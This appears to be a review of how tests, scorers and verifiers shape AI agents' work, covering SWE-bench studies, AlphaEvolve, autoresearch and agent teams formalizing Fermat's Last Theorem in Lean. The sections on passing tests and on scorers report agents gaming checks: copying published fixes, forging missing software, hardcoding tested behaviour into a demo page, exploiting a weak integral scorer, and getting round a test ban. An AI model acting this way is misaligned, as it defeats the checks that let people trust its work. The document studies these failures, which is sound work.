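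In other recent comparisons, too, the model usually mattered more than the harness. Dan and colleagues ran three openly available models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and 69.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) combined several benchmarks in one statistical model and estimated that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) and *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) also varied the model and harness separately, with *ShellBench* covering everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records.

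| Comparison | Spread between models in one harness | Spread between harnesses with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, three models, three harnesses | 6.1–12.5 points | 0.9–7.5 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, 12 models, up to five harnesses | 16.8 points | 4.9–7.2 points |
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models, five harnesses | 47.9 points (median) | 8.3 points (median) |
| Koc and colleagues, the five best models only | 7.9 points (median) | 9.6 points (median) |

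These spreads depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. Eighteen models of very different strength will differ more than five mature harnesses do. Among the five best models in ShellBench, the harness mattered slightly more than the model, so it is an important consideration for someone choosing between two leading models.

The comparisons show that elaborate engineering around the basic feedback loop adds little for strong models. They don't measure what the feedback itself contributes, because all the coding harnesses let the model run tests, even mini-SWE-agent with its single tool. Measuring feedback's contribution requires an experiment that disrupts the loop.

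### Taking the tests away

Lin and colleagues told three agents to fix 200 SWE-bench issues without running tests, and did not install the software that the projects needed to run. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 127 issues under the ban and 131 without it. Codex, OpenAI's harness, fixed 147 under the ban and 148 without it, using GPT-5.2. OpenCode, with a much weaker model, fixed 20 either way. Claude Code sometimes got round the ban, so Lin and colleagues repeated half of its issues with test commands blocked, and it fixed 63 of 100 instead of 67. With so few issues, the experiment could miss a real loss of a few percentage points. Even so, running tests helped far less than one would expect if the agents' success mainly depended on live feedback. The ban also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

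Many of the bugs were easy for these models. The two commercial agents finished 54 to 66% of cases with a single edit, and they nearly always found the right file without running anything. Some of the fixes may also have been in the pretraining data, since the issues are public. Lin and colleagues checked for memorised answers by comparing each agent's patches with and without the ban. Only 1 to 24% were identical, which suggests that the agents were not just reciting memorised patches, though they may still have had some familiarity with the fixes.

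The harder cases suggest that, more generally, an agent that misunderstands an issue tends to write a test with the same misunderstanding. When the commercial agents failed, their patches had passed the agents' own checks 81 to 100% of the time. In the vuls task, an agent that believes the ".app" ending belongs in the name will write a test that expects "Sample.app", and its wrong program will pass.

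Tests that contain information the model lacks have a much larger effect. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, and graded the results with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents' work passed between 148 and 189. In twelve other runs, the agents could use the tests but saw only the names of those that failed. They used the tests in eleven of these runs and passed 221 or 222 each time. In the twelfth, the agent never used them and passed 161.

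Gains are smaller when the visible tests cover only part of the job. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project. Keeping the tests for earlier requests visible raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. Some tasks remain hard even when agents can see every test. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents had to write a whole software project from a description. Showing them every test raised their scores substantially, but the scores stayed below 60%.

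More detail about a failure does not always help. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) supplemented error messages with a step-by-step record of what the program had done. On one set of programming tasks, models that saw this record resubmitted an identical program 8% of the time, down from 28% without it. But when the failing test was hidden, trying to repair a program worked no better than starting afresh with the same budget. On contest problems, the record made almost no difference even when the failing test was visible (28.5% against 27.8%). Models often fail such problems because they have misunderstood them, and then the record only documents a program built on the wrong idea. In those cases, sampling several fresh answers is a better use of computing.

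### From test suites to training environments

The setup used to grade a coding agent can also be used to train one. Each SWE-bench task comes in a *container*, an isolated copy of a computer system with the project and everything it needs to run. Replacing the container resets the task. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. The model works on an issue, then the system runs a test that failed before the fix and uses the result as the reward for a method such as GRPO. DeepSeek had done little of this training for R1, but by the end of 2025 the developers of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 had adopted it. Making these tasks has become a business. Koc and colleagues note that Parsewave, a company that helped to create ShellBench, uses the same method to build training tasks for leading AI laboratories.

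The reward depends on the quality of the tests. Language models write many of them, according to *SWE-RM*, and two attempts that both pass get the same reward even if one is much better. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a model both to write tests and to revise its patches in response to them. The model scored 67.6 on the first attempt and 70.9 after revision. When training used the real tests for each issue instead of generated ones, the first-attempt score was slightly higher, at 68.3, and the score after revision was 72.6.

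Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. When Fan and colleagues left their smallest model with only bash, it kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but no longer had. On one benchmark, 66% of its runs ended after such calls. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

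The experiment by Lin and colleagues is evidence only against the claim that ordinary bug fixes require live feedback. Training on tests affects a model's weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the models' skill came from tests and how much from reading code.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Feedback can help more when thousands of pieces of code have to work together than in ordinary bug fixes, which are short. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Working without internet access, the copies produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the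 Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

The harness was simple, with no agent in charge of the others. Whenever an agent finished a session, a loop restarted it in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work. Agents left notes and progress files for later sessions. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the later one to choose another.

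Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He also adapted the output to the model. The test program printed only a few lines, because long logs fill the context window, and it put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for it. Because the agents would spend hours running tests, a fast option ran only a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

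This worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single huge task with one pass-or-fail result, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler that he could trust. His test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test switched some of Claude's files to GCC and tried again, to narrow down which files were causing the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

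The change from one verdict to many is good evidence that feedback mattered, since the model stayed the same. The model mattered too. When Carlini tried the project on earlier versions of Claude, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that good tests could not make up for a weaker model. The project also had unusually good material to check against, because people had spent decades writing GCC and the test suites. Most new software has no finished version to compare with.

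The agents could not fit the code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors within the 32-kilobyte limit. Theirs came to over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler hands that stage to GCC. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke features that had worked, even after Carlini added automatic checks on every change. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes his verdict that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation".

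### Passing the tests without doing the job

Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. They repaired the vuls task, whose original instructions didn't mention dropping ".app", so agents that followed them faithfully failed the hidden test. All five systems in the comparison solved the task once the instructions included that detail.

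Other tests were too lenient. In a task from another project, flipt, the tests checked how a new cache handled errors but not whether it stored anything, so a cache that did nothing would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks like this. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%, which leaves little room to distinguish the best systems.

Agents also found ways around the tests. One leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once Dan and colleagues blocked the site. With the network closed, some agents forged software they needed but could not download. Their patches passed in the container where they had been working but failed in a clean one, because the patches did not include the forged software. Grading in a clean container prevents this, but an agent can still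 put an imitation inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches.

Agents needed no trick to get near-perfect scores in the data-table experiment, but the scores hid a different problem. Ma and colleagues had asked for a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could build into their own applications. The tests could only exercise the components through a demonstration page. In 7 of the 11 runs in which agents used the tests, they wrote at least part of the tested behaviour directly into that page, and that part of the library was missing or unused. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library at all, and passed 221 tests. To confirm the problem, Ma and colleagues disabled the part of one agent's library that resizes columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that its demonstration page used, 12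 of the 29 failed.

The agents without tests had built real but incomplete libraries, so the feedback improved the behaviour it measured at the expense of the library, which it didn't measure. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, gives agents visible tests to work with and keeps stricter hidden ones for the final score. The hidden tests guard against code written to fit the visible ones, but further tests of the data table's behaviour would not have revealed the missing library. To find that, someone had to look at how the code was organised.

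Open-source maintainers review a patch before they *merge* it, that is, accept it into the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Their reasons could include broken functions, damage to other code or poor quality. Their verdicts can be compared directly with the test results because both cover the same kind of patch for the same issues.

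FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to score patches by the maintainers' standards. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would be willing to merge. The criteria include the quality of the agent's own tests, the style of its code and whether it kept to the scope of the request. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the benchmark treats as essential. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so code quality doesn't account for the whole gap. By September, Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra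 is now available in Devin* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra within 0.4 points of Fable 5 on version 1.1. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

Some of what maintainers care about can be turned into feedback. The agents in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) received a short message after any change that left a function too complicated, and could simplify it before going on. This significantly reduced the build-up of complexity in a few places, and the code did just as well on hidden tests. A program can easily calculate a function's complexity, but it is much harder to score whether a change belongs in a project at all, and the agent still depends on a person to judge that.

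## AlphaEvolve: searching over programs with an automatic scorer

For some problems in mathematics and engineering, a program can calculate how good a solution is, not only whether it passes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses such scores to steer a search through thousands of programs written by language models. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the models are not trained on the problem being solved. Any improvement from the first program to the thousandth therefore comes from the search, which makes AlphaEvolve a good test of whether feedback can improve what a fixed model achieves.

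### How the search works

One problem given to AlphaEvolve is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user writes a starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the scoring function. For the circles, this function runs a program, checks that the resulting circles fit in the square without overlapping, and returns the sum of their radii.

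AlphaEvolve keeps programs and their scores in a database and tries to improve the programs in rounds, many of which run at once. In each round, it picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user. A language model replies with a change, written as lines to find and lines to replace them with. AlphaEvolve applies the change, scores the new program and adds it to the database, where it can become the starting point for a later round.

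If AlphaEvolve always worked on the current best program, the database would soon fill with near-copies of it. To avoid this, it borrows from two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each kind and one that lets separate populations develop side by side. It can also give new programs easy tests first and drop those that do badly. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

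AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It also benefits from larger models, which FunSearch did not.

In most of the mathematical work, the evolving program is itself a search procedure. It starts from the best solution so far, runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best solution it finds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that this helps because one slow call to a language model starts a search that can try millions of candidates, each using little compute.

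### Results in mathematics and computing

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often by a little. In one circle-packing problem, it raised the sum of the circles' radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

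The most publicised result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the new method has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he puts the count for matrices of ordinary numbers between 50 and 144. He is also unsure how much the extra sphere AlphaEvolve found matters, since the proven upper limit is 868 spheres.

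The gains in computing are easier to value. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The scorer was a simulator running past workloads, and its results matched measurements taken after Google adopted the rule. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had raised a neural network's rate of finding workable power flows for electricity grids from 14% to over 88%.

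### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

Davis complained that DeepMind had described only the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later reported on all 67 problems they tried. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

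Expert advice made a large difference. In one problem about sets of whole numbers, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve could not beat the existing bound of 2.6571 until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. It then reached 2.6390. In another, it fell short of the best known construction until they told it how small a solution could be. It then found solutions of that size, though they gave it no hint about how to build one.

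On other problems, AlphaEvolve fell short even with hints. The exact constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, a classical result in analysis, is about 1.5675. The examples AlphaEvolve found without hints proved that the constant is at least 1.508, and hints raised this bound only to about 1.533. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to work out, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

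The search also exploited weak scorers. In the first problem the group attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the scorer estimated integrals (areas under curves) numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and the score impossibly high. This is reward hacking without any training, since selecting for high scores was enough to produce it. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which are harder to exploit this way.

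### What was lost without each part

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and reran it on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Without evolution, when the model received the same starting program every time, results were worse on both problems for the same computing budget. They were also worse on both when the prompt contained no background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small model or when it could change only one part of the program. The paper plots these results as curves averaged over three runs and gives no numbers, so it is hard to say how much each part adds.

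All of these experiments kept the scorer. In the one without evolution, AlphaEvolve could still score every program and keep the best, so that experiment measures how much building on earlier programs helps.

A weaker model can still cost less overall. On a fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a strong one, but its output cost about a thirtieth as much per token. Beating the published record with the cheap model cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

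### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asking for more. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models.

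Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows four of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Independent samples, $20 | Sampling in rounds, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
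| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best published circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three runs without the hints. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three $20 methods then reached 0.3482.

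The comparison has limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and on the sphere problem every method given a $20 budget did far worse than AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

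Evidence also suggests that the design of the search matters. In the ablation by Novikov and colleagues, evolution did better than repeated sampling from one starting program. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another evolutionary system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and a second open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) may help to explain why simple sampling does so well. It examines 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with 100 rounds in each run. In the mathematical runs, a median of only six edits separated the best program from the starting one, and most of the other rounds contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common edits changed numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure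 were more likely to raise its score. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program, by contrast, took 15 successive changes. Evolution probably helps most on problems like that one, where a good solution depends on a long chain of improvements.

This dispute is about how to choose the programs that go into the next prompt. The simple methods also run every program and use the scorer to pick the winner, so their success isn't evidence against the value of feedback.

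### Autoresearch: the same loop on training code

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent improves the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes something, such as the model's depth or how fast its weights adjust, then trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise restores the previous version. Autoresearch works on one current program, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a database of many.

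The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Garry's List explains that this doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare different designs fairly. Each experiment trains for a fixed five minutes, so a change can't win just by training for longer. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, and VentureBeat reports a run of 126 experiments.

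According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy applied 20 of the agent's changes to a larger model and sped up its training by 11%. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. This may be partly because the agent tests every change on the same text. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, 100 useless changes will produce about five false successes.

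Programs without a language model can run this loop too. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, giving each 24 hours. The agent that edited code was competitive, but classical optimisation programs found similarly good settings about four times faster. The best method showed a language model the internal state of a classical optimiser, and a model with only 0.8 billion weights was enough. The study's language models had at most 27 billion weights, so stronger ones might do better alone. But on this task, a classical program with a quick and reliable score can achieve much of the gain without a pretrained model.

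### A score the search can climb

A search needs a way to tell which failed attempts are closer to success. In the sphere problem, a scorer that only checked whether 593 spheres fit would give almost every attempt a score of zero. Georgiev and colleagues instead measured the distance *d* between the centres of each pair of spheres. Spheres of radius 1 overlap if *d* is less than 2, so each overlapping pair added a penalty of 2 − *d*. An arrangement with a total penalty of 0.3 ranks ahead of one with 0.5, although both are invalid. AlphaEvolve can therefore keep reducing the penalty until the spheres essentially fit. In a problem about cylinders that touch one another, a score based on distances also worked better than a count of touching cylinders.

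Partial credit can also mislead a search. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), AlphaEvolve had to construct ways to divide certain mathematical structures. It tended to get stuck on programs that worked only for small examples, unless the scorer gave points only for correct constructions. The score also has to measure what the user wants. On one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

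Finding a suitable score can take much longer than the few hours Georgiev and colleagues needed on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

The scorer has to be practical to run thousands of times. If a search tries 5,000 programs and each runs for 1,000 seconds, scoring them takes about 58 days of computer time, but 100 computers can finish in about 14 hours with no human involvement. Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems that can be scored automatically, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

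## Fermat's Last Theorem: one proof formalized with two setups

In 2026, Anthropic twice used teams of AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a different model and different software for running the agents (the harness) each time. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents had to *formalize* it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The goal and the verifier were the same both times, so the two runs look like a test of how much the harness matters.

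### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a *type*, a category of object like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has that type. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that someone writing a proof can put "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean then checks that the statement is well formed and treats it as unproved. A finished proof contains no "sorry" and adds no assumptions to Lean's standard axioms.

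Wiles's proof is 129 pages long, but like any proof for human readers it skips obvious steps and builds on earlier publications. A Lean proof must include every step, and if a cited result is missing from Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, someone has to formalize that too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has five years of funding to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s.

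When an agent submits a proof, Lean either accepts it or returns error messages with line numbers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, includes a file that failed with the message "Ambiguous term" on several lines. The agent worked out that Mathlib uses the name Gamma for both a function on complex numbers and a family of groups, and decided to write out the full name of the one it meant. This feedback is more precise than a failed test, but it helps less with the mathematics. Lean can reject an attempted proof of a false statement, but it does not report that the statement is false unless someone proves the opposite.

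Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an earlier system, used Lean's proof-checking results for both search and reinforcement learning. Its proofs helped DeepMind reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic instead ran general-purpose models as agents that read Lean's messages and revised their files.

### Eleven days on Prove2Me

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the Prove2Me platform, reports that the agents also duplicated work. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher directing the project, moved them to Prove2Me, which he had designed with colleagues at Columbia.

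Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement once the platform has accepted it. Agents divide the work with *proof-sketches*, which prove one theorem assuming certain others are true. Chen, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture is that if you choose more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. The proof-sketch derives this from three main lemmas and a small auxiliary one. An agent can then prove each lemma as a separate task, without downloading or compiling the main theorem. If a lemma is too hard, the agent can split it in the same way. When all the lemmas have proofs, the platform marks the conjecture as proved.

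For Fermat's Last Theorem, the graph of statements and their dependencies served as the project's memory. Any agent could query it to find unproved statements that were ready to work on. Agents did not have to edit the same files, and changing a proof did not force Lean to recompile everything that depended on it. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse.

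Splitting a theorem can produce a false lemma. Lean will accept a proof sketch that relies on one, but nobody can complete it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. A second agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The agents caught this error using their own mathematical judgement, without help from Lean.

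The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Dozens of agents, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about 6 billion tokens. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also adapted 106 files from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's.

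After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, Anthropic still had to check the proof as a whole, because the platform compiles each proof against only the statements it relies on and so can't rule out two theorems whose proofs assume each other. Anthropic recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built all of them as a single project. It also ran nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's core checker, which accepted the entire proof. A second checker is useful because Lean itself has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof of the theorem that appears as checked in Lean 4.33.1. The bug behind it affected every stable version up to that one.

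### A thousand agents with a database

Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance for the second run, which it published in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib, but no internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They combined their files through Git, a standard version-control system, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted to the shared copy.

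The prompt contained instructions for the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and for the helpers to expect work from the lead. The agents worked out the rest of the organisation themselves. During the run, the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

This team started with more mathematical material, however. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

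| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Lead agent, shared database and Git |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional | None |
| Task-specific starting material | One-line statement of the theorem, work from failed attempts, files from human projects | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch, 47 proved lemmas |
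| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second run was about nine times faster. It used a third of the tokens and produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. The team was more than ten times as large, so the average agent wrote far less per hour than in the first run. Many of the agents may have been waiting for Lean or for a task.

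Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output tokens would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second. The total would be higher because agents also use input tokens when they read files, notes and error messages.

### What the comparison can show

The model, the number of agents, the harness and the starting material all changed between the runs, so nobody can attribute the improvement to any one of them. The contribution of the starting material is especially hard to measure. Forty-seven lemmas are few compared with 29,511 theorems, but a single lemma can rest on thousands of others. The list of milestones also saved work. The agents in the first run had to find useful intermediate statements and weed out false ones, whereas the second team was given its main milestones.

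Prove2Me accounts for part of the difference in length. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the first proof, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere, because agents had proved each theorem in isolation. Another 2.5 million lines were generated boilerplate. Isolating the theorems let agents work in parallel but made the proof longer. Without the copies and boilerplate, the first proof would still have roughly 8 million lines, four times the length of the second. More direct arguments, a stronger model or the supplied lemmas could explain the rest.

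After the first run, DAPLab called the result evidence that agents' environments matter as much as the models. The failed attempts give this some support, because the agents succeeded only once they had a reliable record of the project. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment either, and the successful run reused some work from the failed attempts, which makes up about 7% of the proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The second run shows that a later model with a head start does not need a platform built for mathematics. Its agents still needed a record they could all read and update, but a general-purpose database was enough.

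It also weakens one argument for Prove2Me's design. Chen, Lu and colleagues had pointed out that large teams using Git are delayed when all their changes have to pass through a single queue, but a thousand agents finished the proof with Git in little more than a day. The fixed milestones may have helped by keeping the agents' work separate.

A cleaner experiment would give both models the same starting material and run each in both harnesses. Chen, Lu and colleagues recommend holding the model fixed because their own case studies have the same weakness. In one, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines of Lean for about $400. An earlier project by another group had used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to formalize a different textbook in 130,000 lines. The saving could come from the newer models or the new harness, and the two costs are not directly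 comparable because one is a flat subscription fee and the other is metered use.

Both Fermat runs had Lean's feedback, so comparing them does not measure what that feedback contributed. The agents' knowledge of the literature was clearly important too. In the second run, they could not look up Wiles's argument, so beyond the material they received they had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The first run's timeline shows agents trying to recall particular propositions from Wiles's paper. Their memory was not always reliable: one agent first recalled a number as 1, noticed that this did not fit a known formula, and settled on the correct value of 2. Fermat's Last Theorem has both an excellent verifier and thousands of pages of relevant writing, so success here fits both the feedback explanation and the written-data explanation.

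### What Lean cannot check

Lean can't detect when a formal statement doesn't match what its author meant, a problem Gupta and Joshi describe. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly requires *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Subtler mistakes, such as a missing condition, can be hard to spot. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

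The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement mentions only whole numbers and powers. An automatic comparison confirmed that Anthropic's version of the statement matches the one in Mathlib. An unsuitable definition in the middle of the proof might have made a step harder, but it could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem. In much of modern mathematics, though, a theorem's statement depends on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes its meaning. Even in this proof, the results with famous names, such as Mazur's theorem, are restricted versions. The project's documentation includes a warning not to cite them as formalizations of the general theorems.

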